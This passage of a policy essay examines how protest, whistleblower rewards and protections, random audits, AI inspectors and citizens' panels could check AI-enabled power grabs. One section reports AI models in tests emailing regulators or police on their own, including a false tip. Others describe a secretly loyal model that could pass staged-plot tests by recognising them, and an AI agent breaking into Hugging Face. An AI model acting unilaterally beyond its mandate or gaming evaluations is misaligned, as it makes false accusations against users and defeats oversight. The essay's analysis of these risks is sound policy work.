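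These success rates probably overstate how often protest works. The data include only campaigns that had already become fairly large, so attempts that police stopped at the start don't count as failures. People may also choose peaceful methods more often where they expect them to work, although Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Activists often treat the figure as a target, but Chenoweth warned against this in a 2020 review, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. With more data, there were two exceptions: Brunei's 1962 revolt, which failed with about 4% taking part, and Bahrain's uprising after 2011, which failed with about 6%. Most successful campaigns never reached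 3.5%, and a movement that reaches it without wider public support may still fail. The figure also comes from attempts to bring down governments or win independence, so it doesn't show how many people it would take to change an AI company's behaviour.

The few thousand people outside the Assembly in Seoul were far below the threshold, but they only had to help delay the soldiers for a couple of hours so the legislature could vote to lift martial law. Citizens whose courts and legislature have already given in would need far more people.

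Mass resistance has also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010.

Chenoweth suggests several reasons besides size. Recent movements have relied heavily on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which put more economic pressure on a government. Organising online lets people gather a crowd before they have built an organisation that can negotiate or survive arrests. Governments have also learned from one another how to monitor and divide their opponents. A personal AI that makes demonstrations even easier to call would not solve these problems, though it could help a small union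 plan a long strike.

### Would rulers still need people?

Strikes, tax refusal and mutiny work because a ruler needs the people who stop cooperating. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that this dependence grew with industrialisation, which brought workers together in cities and made states rely on broad taxes and mass armies. AI could weaken this dependence in several ways.

A strike would matter less if national production barely fell when people stopped working, and so would a tax boycott if the government got most of its money from a few AI companies. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar compared such a government to oil-rich autocracies. She pointed out that today a ruler can lock up a worker but can't take away her ability to work, which gives even a poor person something to withhold. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that obedient AI would also take away soldiers'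 power to refuse orders.

As of late 2026, people still have most of this leverage. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* accepts that heavy investment in AI doesn't show workers have become economically irrelevant. According to the Congressional Budget Office, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, and corporate income tax supplied 11%. Employers withhold much of the tax on individuals from paychecks, so a mass tax boycott would have been difficult even without AI.

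Armies still depend on people too. The US Department of Defense's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, while the US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. Those systems also need supplies and maintenance. Hadshar said in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at its level then. AI has improved a lot since, and her argument depends on it continuing to improve until it can do most or all human work.

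One reply is that a few essential workers could stop everything. If AI did 95% of a country's work but people still ran the power stations, their workers would have more leverage than they do now. But a small group is easier to pay off, replace or arrest. Most citizens would also have to hope that these workers shared their aims.

The staff of AI companies already have this kind of leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company couldn't have continued without them, but they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee him. Less specialised workers have also organised, though they have less power to stop production. Computer Weekly (2026) describes an association that 339 Kenyan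 data workers founded in February 2025 to seek better pay and recognition for the people who help train AI.

Another reply is that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway remained democratic after it became rich from oil because it already had strong institutions and a public that expected to share the wealth. This is encouraging for democracies that set rules before AI replaces many workers. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed them.

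### Towns against data centres

AI companies also need land, electricity and planning permission, and Americans have been withholding all three. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

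Disruptions fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These were still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. One petition against a project in Tennessee collected over 500,000 signatures.

Those totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a narrower count by Relae, a climate company, which found 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their planned investment at an estimated $64 billion. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

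Voters then opposed data centres directly. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found 41 local ballot measures on data centres on November 3, and all but one went against the data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts votes in thirteen states. She also notes that the AI industry's election spending had little effect, though the candidates it opposed were also running on many other issues.

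This is good evidence that people will organise against AI companies and can win. It also fits the conditions that helped in Seoul: a planned data centre is easy to see, and the council must decide by a set date and can legally refuse. People don't seem to need to live near a data centre to oppose one. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, although the others may still expect higher electricity bills.

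The opposition has not stopped the industry. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, describes record data centre construction in the first half of 2026, and the largest US technology companies planned to spend $725 billion that year, most of it on data centres. A company that loses in one town can try another, but that may become harder. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, finds that more state and local governments are imposing restrictions before anyone proposes a project.

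A town council can refuse a new data centre, but it can't decide who controls the AI running in an existing one. The campaigns could give legislators more time to write rules if they slow the whole industry, but the largest companies could gain a bigger share of computing power if the campaigns mainly stop smaller developers. The campaigners mostly want to keep their bills down and protect their water and surroundings, so they might accept a well-designed data centre even if it worsened the concentration of power.

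### AI for organisers and for rulers

AI could help people overcome the gap in Granovetter's second crowd, where one person protests and nobody joins. Suppose each of the 100 people privately tells a trusted system how many others would have to join before she would. The system calculates that if all 100 went together, each would have 99 companions, enough for even the most cautious. It tells them all to go at noon. The protest grows from one person to 100, though nobody has changed her mind or taken a bigger risk than she wanted.

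A pledge system only works if the pledges come from real people who keep them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites research on seven datasets from X, covering events between 2018 and 2021, in which bots made up about 20% of participating accounts on average and about 43% for the 2020 US election. A ruler could fill a pledge system with fake supporters who never turn up, and after one such failure few people would trust it again. Checking identities would keep the fake supporters out, but it would also create a list of dissidents that the police could seize.

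AI might also help rival groups agree on limits to a ruler's power before the ruler violates them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The mediator collected people's opinions on divisive British political questions and drafted statements that the whole group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreeing on a statement is much easier than risking arrest for it, but Weingast's two groups would at least know each other's positions.

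Rulers seem to know that coordination threatens them more than complaint does. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online. They were much more likely to delete posts that could bring people together to act, even when the posts supported the government.

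Surveillance lets a ruler target people as well as posts. In Granovetter's first crowd, arresting the one person with a threshold of 0 would prevent the whole protest. Finding such people used to require many officers and informers, some of whom might have sympathised with them. Barez and colleagues describe a Chinese platform in Xinjiang that combines cameras, wireless networks and police checkpoints to flag people the authorities consider risky. Democracies use some of the same tools. The Metropolitan Police in London have used live facial recognition at protests, and Barez and colleagues note that courts review such uses only months later, after people may already have been frightened away.

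There is evidence that AI surveillance helps governments suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that places that had bought more of it later had less unrest under conditions that usually encourage protest. The study covers one country with a strong state, and the technology was much less capable than today's.

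Protesters can use AI defensively, for instance to scramble their faces in images. Barez and colleagues expect an arms race, in which an update to the recognition software can defeat a disguise and platforms can ban the tools. The first person to protest most needs a working disguise, because she has no crowd to hide in.

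## Can reporting be made worth the risk to those who know?

The first employee to report misconduct at an AI company may know things that no outsider could find out, such as who ordered a change to a model's training or what a chief executive has promised a minister. But she takes nearly all the risk of speaking, while everyone shares the benefit. Governments can help by protecting her from retaliation and by paying her. Both measures have a decent record against fraud, where there is usually money to recover.

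### An engineer's calculation

Suppose an engineer discovers a fraud that will cost 300 million people, including her, $1 each. If she reports it, she has a 10% chance of stopping it, so her expected gain is ten cents. But her employer has a 60% chance of retaliating and ending a career worth $1 million to her, so her expected loss is $600,000.

Under a law against retaliation, she might get her job back or win compensation. If that made up 70% of her losses on average, her expected loss would fall to $180,000. A reward would raise her expected gain. If the company paid a $20 million penalty and she got 20% of it, she would receive $4 million, and a 10% chance of that is worth $400,000.

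| | No reward | 20% of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −$600,000 | −$200,000 |
| Protection | −$180,000 | +$220,000 |

With these numbers, a selfish engineer would speak only if she had both protection and a reward. An engineer who cares somewhat about strangers needs less help. A 10% chance of saving the public $300 million is worth $30 million to the public, so even with no law she would speak if she gave strangers 2% of the weight she gives herself. With protection alone, 0.6% would be enough.

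The figures are invented, but AI workers have faced losses this large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Disputes like this are hard for an outsider to settle, so the 70% in the example may be generous.

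Some losses are hard to compensate. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012) points out that an employee's friends are often her colleagues, and that they may shun her. It cites *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a survey of 22 employees who had successfully reported fraud. Six described divorces or other serious trouble at home. The whistleblowers said the prospect of a reward had not motivated them. People may not like to admit to that motive, but even without it, a reward can help someone who wants to speak and can't afford to.

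### Suing for a share

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call these qui tam suits. The whistleblower files her complaint under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it while the Justice Department investigates. The department can then take over the case or leave her to pursue it herself. A company found liable can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties.

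A whistleblower who brings a successful suit under the False Claims Act typically receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before. New and earlier suits together accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Some of that money may never be paid, because the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary is appealing, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

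Unlike most complaints, a qui tam suit can go ahead even when officials aren't interested. Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) attributes $2.3 billion of the year's recoveries to suits the government had declined to join. The government can still ask a court to dismiss a suit over the whistleblower's objection.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays for tips instead. A tipster who volunteers original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties receives 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports awards totaling just over $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. One person whose information had greatly helped an investigation got nothing, because the agency had collected no money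 by the time it ruled on her award.

A reward encourages people to report only if they expect to receive it, and the programme has recently become less generous. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC turned down all 24 claims it decided that quarter, after a year with the lowest total since 2017. By August, total payments for fiscal year 2026 were running slightly ahead of the previous year, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that the average award had never been smaller.

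### Do rewards bring more fraud to light?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed it. Employees exposed the most, with 17% of cases, while the SEC found only 6.6%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Reporters and industry regulators also found many. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% were fired, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

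In health care, the government pays many of the bills, so an employee who finds fraud can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in industries where such suits weren't available. This is the best evidence that rewards lead people to report fraud when they would otherwise keep quiet, but it comes from few cases. The overall rate was 17%, which implies that health care made up about a ninth of the sample, or at most 24 of the study's 216 frauds. Health care also differs from other industries in ways besides the reward, such as that false billing leaves records many employees can see.

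Rewards can also deter future fraud. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied several successful suits over fraud against Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He estimated that settlements of $1.9 billion deterred enough further overbilling to save Medicare nearly $19 billion. In one case, about fraudulent spine surgery, patients' health also improved modestly. Because he chose successful suits, an average suit probably saves much less. In a wider comparison of companies, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, Heemin Lee found that state laws letting private citizens sue and share the proceeds seemed to reduce corporate fraud.

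Rewards could also attract false claims. Dyck and colleagues looked for this and found no sign that the stronger incentives in health care produced more frivolous suits. But a tip takes only minutes to file, while a lawsuit takes years and a lawyer's time. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency permanently barred five people that year, which it can do to anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards. A serial complainer loses very little from such a ban, but it also doesn't deter an employee with one honest report.

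Business groups object more to the size of the awards. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap them at $15 million, and at 10% of the recovery for employees who sue without first using their company's internal reporting system. The $15 million cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years, by the institute's calculation. The engineer in the example would still come out ahead, since a 10% chance of $15 million is worth $1.5 million, but a senior AI researcher with $50 million in company shares would not. The 10% cap would also penalize an employee for not telling the company first, even if she suspected her chief executive of plotting to seize power and would be foolish to do so.

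### What AI workers can rely on

Employees who expose a dangerous AI project can lack the legal protection that most accountants who report fraud have. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, most US whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the worst risks from advanced AI aren't illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

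Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected employees who report breaches of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

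The European Union protects more people. Its general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company, to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, which opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive can also protect someone who goes straight to the press, for example if she has good reason to think the authorities are colluding with the culprit.

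Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The House version also covers contractors, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). An employee who suffered retaliation could win back her job and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), but the Senate bill had not advanced since its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal in August.

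| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses, breaches of federal law and substantial, specific dangers |
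| Where | State attorney general, federal authorities, the company | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the company |
| Reward | None | None | None |

Congress could also pass an AI law without these protections. In June, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a part on whistleblowers. Its sponsors then turned some of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions audits and incident reports but no whistleblower protection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new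 substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, which could make it harder for states to add whistleblower protections themselves. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a floor vote by mid-September.

### A plot without a fine

None of these AI laws rewards people for reporting, and copying the SEC's programme wouldn't help much against a power grab. If a company builds a secret loyalty into an army's AI, there may be no stolen money to recover and no fine to share. A government could offer a fixed award instead. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of success, the award would have to exceed $1.8 million for an engineer with legal protection and $6 million for one without. If she also had to give up $50 million in shares to report the plot, it would have to exceed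 $500 million. Plotters who expect to control a country can promise her even more.

Governments could use their contracts to bring some plots under the False Claims Act. Suppose a company sells an army $200 million worth of AI and certifies that the system has no hidden loyalties. If an engineer sues and proves that the certification was a lie and the system was therefore worthless, the company could owe $600 million, and her share would be $90 million to $180 million. That might tempt even a wealthy employee. It would also give the company's lawyers a reason to investigate before signing. But the scheme only works if the buyer didn't want the hidden loyalty. If the president did, his Justice Department could ask the court to dismiss her suit.

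Paying whistleblowers a share of the damages can also encourage them to wait, since the damages grow as a fraud continues. The SEC cut eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblowers had unreasonably delayed reporting. The government can still recover money if a fraud is reported late, but a late report of a coup may be useless.

Even protection without a reward depends on what counts as a harm. A takeover that killed nobody and damaged no property could fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, leaving an employee who reported it without the law's protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a similar definition and excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". That exclusion would probably cover the president with the obedient civil service if the courts had allowed his order. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially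 report a "critical safety incident", including one that involves a model in internal use. Its list of incidents includes a model deceiving its own developer, but not a model deceiving everyone else on its developer's orders.

Grassley's wording is better for this purpose, because an army whose AI secretly obeys one man is a danger to national security. The EU's rules are weaker here because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Reporting a plot that relied on such a system might therefore not count as reporting a breach.

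Reports must also go to someone who isn't part of the plot. An employee could take a company's secret to a regulator, but a report about the government may reach the people it accuses. In February 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who ran the office that protects federal whistleblowers, and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued. Having several possible recipients is safer than having one, because Congress, a state attorney general and a foreign regulator are unlikely to all be part of the same plot, although each may fail to act.

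### Fewer people who could tell

Rewards and protection can encourage reporting only if a person knows about the abuse. Today, hundreds of people may work on a major model. If 100 of them know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. If AI systems have taken over most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 14%. To bring it back to 99.4%, each of the three would need an 82% chance of reporting.

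No reward is likely to raise the rate that far, especially as a plotter could choose three people for their loyalty and watch them much more easily than he could watch 100. The volunteer's dilemma is less of a problem in such a small group, but the plotter would quickly work out who had talked.

A law could require companies to keep more people involved, for example by having at least ten employees from different departments approve any change to a model that the government will use. If each of the ten independently had a 5% chance of reporting a problem, there would be a 40% chance of at least one report. The rule would slow companies down, and they might fill the positions with people who approve everything. Even so, it might protect the public better than a larger reward for the last three insiders.

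### Should AI systems report wrongdoing?

If AI systems do most of the work, they may be the only witnesses to wrongdoing. They have no career to lose or family to support, and in tests some have already contacted the authorities on their own. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, working for a fictional drug company, emailed regulators about falsified trial data. The researchers had given it access to email, strong evidence and instructions to act boldly. The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench and found that models from several other companies would do much the same.

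Many users were alarmed, with good reason. An AI system often sees only part of a situation, and someone could plant false evidence to trick it into accusing an innocent person or leaking documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one false tip to the Philadelphia police, but if AI agents carried out a billion tasks a day and made a false accusation in one task in a million, they would make 1,000 false accusations every day. People would also stop trusting an assistant that might report them. And the company that trains the model would decide what counts as wrongdoing, which would give it a kind of police power over its customers.

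Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts that an AI system could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no system for handling such reports. Instead, it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This refusal is meant to serve the same purpose as that of the soldiers and officials who stopped past plots by refusing to take part.

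For an AI model, refusing to help is safer than accusing someone, because a mistaken refusal usually does less damage. But a refusal alerts nobody outside the company, and a plotter can retrain the model or use another. As a compromise, models could send concerns to one outside body, such as an independent auditor, whose staff would investigate before accusing anyone. The channel would have to bypass the chief executive, and a law would probably have to require it, since few executives would set it up voluntarily.

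A secretly loyal model would not use the channel. The auditor could test for this by staging fake plots and seeing whether the model reported them, but a model that recognised the tests could report every fake plot and still not report a real one.

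## Can the watching be done by a few on behalf of everyone?

An auditor who stages fake plots to test an AI model needs the public to fund the work but not to follow it. More of the watching could work this way. A country could send inspectors, choose some citizens by lottery, give better tools to people who already watch for a living, or let personal AIs keep watch without being prompted. All of these would still need money, access to the evidence and someone willing to act on the findings.

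### Audits by lottery

Brazil's audit lottery helped some voters judge their mayors in 2004, and it also reduced later corruption. By February 2015 the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 were repeat audits. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used these to compare towns that had been audited before with towns that hadn't. The lottery had determined which towns were audited earlier, and all of them faced the same risk of another audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely.

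An 8% reduction is modest. Auditors found that towns had diverted about 30% of the money examined, so a reduction of that size would still leave more than 27% diverted. But according to the 2016 working paper version of the study, each extra audit also reduced corruption by 7.5% in neighbouring towns that had local media. Mayors seem to have learned from their neighbours' audits that they could really be audited too.

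Avis and colleagues then built a model to work out why the audits helped. Fear of prosecution and other legal trouble accounted for 72% of the reduction in corruption, and elections for much less. In the model, raising the chance of an audit by a tenth cuts corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again. Telling every town about its neighbours' audits would do little, because some mayors would then overestimate the risk and others would underestimate it. These model predictions are less certain than the comparison between towns, but they suggest that publicity works best when prosecutors also read the reports.

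The programme was also hard to corrupt. Auditors earned good salaries, worked in teams and could not choose which projects to examine, because these were drawn at random. Mayors could not prepare for an audit because they did not know when it would come. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, audits followed a timetable, and research cited by Avis and colleagues found that they reduced corruption before elections but that the benefit faded by later rounds.

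An AI company could face the same uncertainty if inspectors picked its internal systems at random. However, Brazil's auditors were looking for problems such as a school that had been paid for but never built. A secret loyalty in an AI system is much harder to recognise, and fear of prosecution does little to deter a company from doing something that no law forbids.

### Who can inspect an AI company now?

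The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. An evaluation can include access to source code, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

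The office can evaluate a model if the documents don't answer its questions or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk. This is quite different from random inspection because it depends partly on a warning. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also calls technical discussions with companies the office's "first tool of choice".

The office is small for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If the safety team were split equally among five leading developers, each would get fewer than eight people. By comparison, Brazil sent 10 to 15 people to a single town, though only for a week or two. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027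 budget.

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The United States has a testing centre with much less power, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that this division of the Commerce Department receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. For every dollar it receives, the largest US technology companies planned to spend about $72,500 in 2026. Companies share their models with it voluntarily. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April,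 the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its findings.

ABC News also reports that the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more attention and money, but it also moves the inspectors closer to one of the people they might need to inspect. The public can't judge the arrangement well because the White House did not release the voluntary framework for testing models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

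Congress could create a stronger agency, but it can no longer protect its leaders as it once could. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old rule that had let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. An inspector who found that the civil service's AI obeyed the president personally would have to report it knowing that he could fire her.

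### Who chooses the auditor?

American states have started to rely on private auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law signed in July that makes Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to get an annual independent audit. The audits don't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California has since passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

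In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, who checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists the risks that framework has to cover: help with weapons, autonomous attacks and models escaping their developer's control. A model that perfectly obeyed its developer's chief executive while he took over a government might pass the audit. Even audits this limited are hard to get into law. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence.

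Auditors have a reason to go easy on the companies that hire them, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a solution. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

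Illinois could copy this by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditor by lot. It would work less well if only three or four firms could audit a leading model and all of them hoped to win other business from the developers.

### A hundred citizens chosen by lottery

A president can fire an inspector, but he has less power over a hundred members of a citizens' panel or assembly who will return to their ordinary jobs in a month. Organisers invite people at random and pick a group that resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations, usually over several weekends.

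A seat on a panel gives a citizen a much better reason to learn about an issue than a vote in an election does. Suppose she is one of 100 members who decide by majority, and every possible split among the other 99 is equally likely. She then has a 1% chance of deciding the result, which is 600,000 times the average American's chance of deciding a presidential election. If the others instead vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, her chance is about 8%.

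If the better decision is worth $10,000 to a panel member, a 1% chance of deciding the outcome is worth $100 to her, and an 8% chance is worth $800. Governments don't always follow a panel's advice. If they follow it half the time, these values fall to $50 and $400. Three minutes with an AI, at a cost of $1, is worth it in both cases. Ten hours of reading, at a cost of $200, is worth it to a selfish member only if the panel is evenly divided, but if she cares even slightly about other people, it is worth it in both cases.

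People on panels do learn. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) studied 301 people who spent a weekend in Manchester in 1994 discussing crime. Afterwards, they could answer more factual questions about it, and many had changed their minds about policy. But most people have some experience of crime, and a panel on AI contracts would depend far more on its experts.

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly ignore the invitation. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, put the usual acceptance rate at 2% to 5%. Climate Assembly UK did slightly better in 2019, when it wrote to 30,000 households and 1,748 people accepted. The organisers chose 110 of them, balancing the group by age, education, region and concern about climate change, among other things, but they could do little about the group containing only people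 willing to take part.

Governments mostly followed the panels' advice in the cases on record. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) had information on what happened after 55 panels. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, all of them in 36% and none in 11%. But panels whose results were tracked probably did better than average, and a local plan is easier to accept than a limit on a president's power.

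France's climate convention was less successful. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", and it produced 149. When its members met again in 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. In the United States, *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) sees little interest in citizen deliberation from senior decision-makers under either Trump or Biden.

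Each of California's 58 counties has a civil grand jury, usually of 19 residents, which investigates local government. Officials must reply to its findings in writing within 60 or 90 days, though they can disagree with them. A national version for AI could have the power to publish an inspector's report that the government had withheld. But it would need access to secrets, and the government would have an obvious excuse for denying that access.

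Reber thinks AI could help panels by translating, summarising and moderating their discussions, but that it mostly hasn't done so yet. Researchers know how to judge a translation but are much worse at judging whether a summary of a political argument fairly represents everyone in it, so whoever supplied the software could influence the panel without its members noticing. A panel's funders could also influence it. Climate Assembly UK cost £520,000, with £120,000 coming from Parliament and the rest from two charitable foundations, one of which promotes action on climate change.

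### Better tools for people who watch for a living

Hadshar concedes that narrower groups probably matter more than the general public, which makes sense in Downs's terms. Journalists, judges and legislators' researchers are paid to know things, so their motive doesn't depend on a one-in-60-million chance of deciding an election. Some of them can also act on what they learn. A judge can order a company to hand over documents, and a committee can refuse to fund a programme.

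In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar also worries that AI could replace the government and court staff who might have objected to a power grab. Better tools could add to this danger if a court used them to justify employing fewer people.

Volunteers in Brazil have already tried the idea on a small scale. In 2016 they raised money from the public for Serenata de Amor, a project that checked the expenses of members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Its software, Rosie, flagged more than 8,000 suspicious claims, such as unusually expensive meals or receipts from two distant cities on the same day. In early 2017 the volunteers reported 629 claims by 216 deputies to the Chamber. These came to about R$379,000 (roughly $120,000 at the time), or about R$600 per claim.

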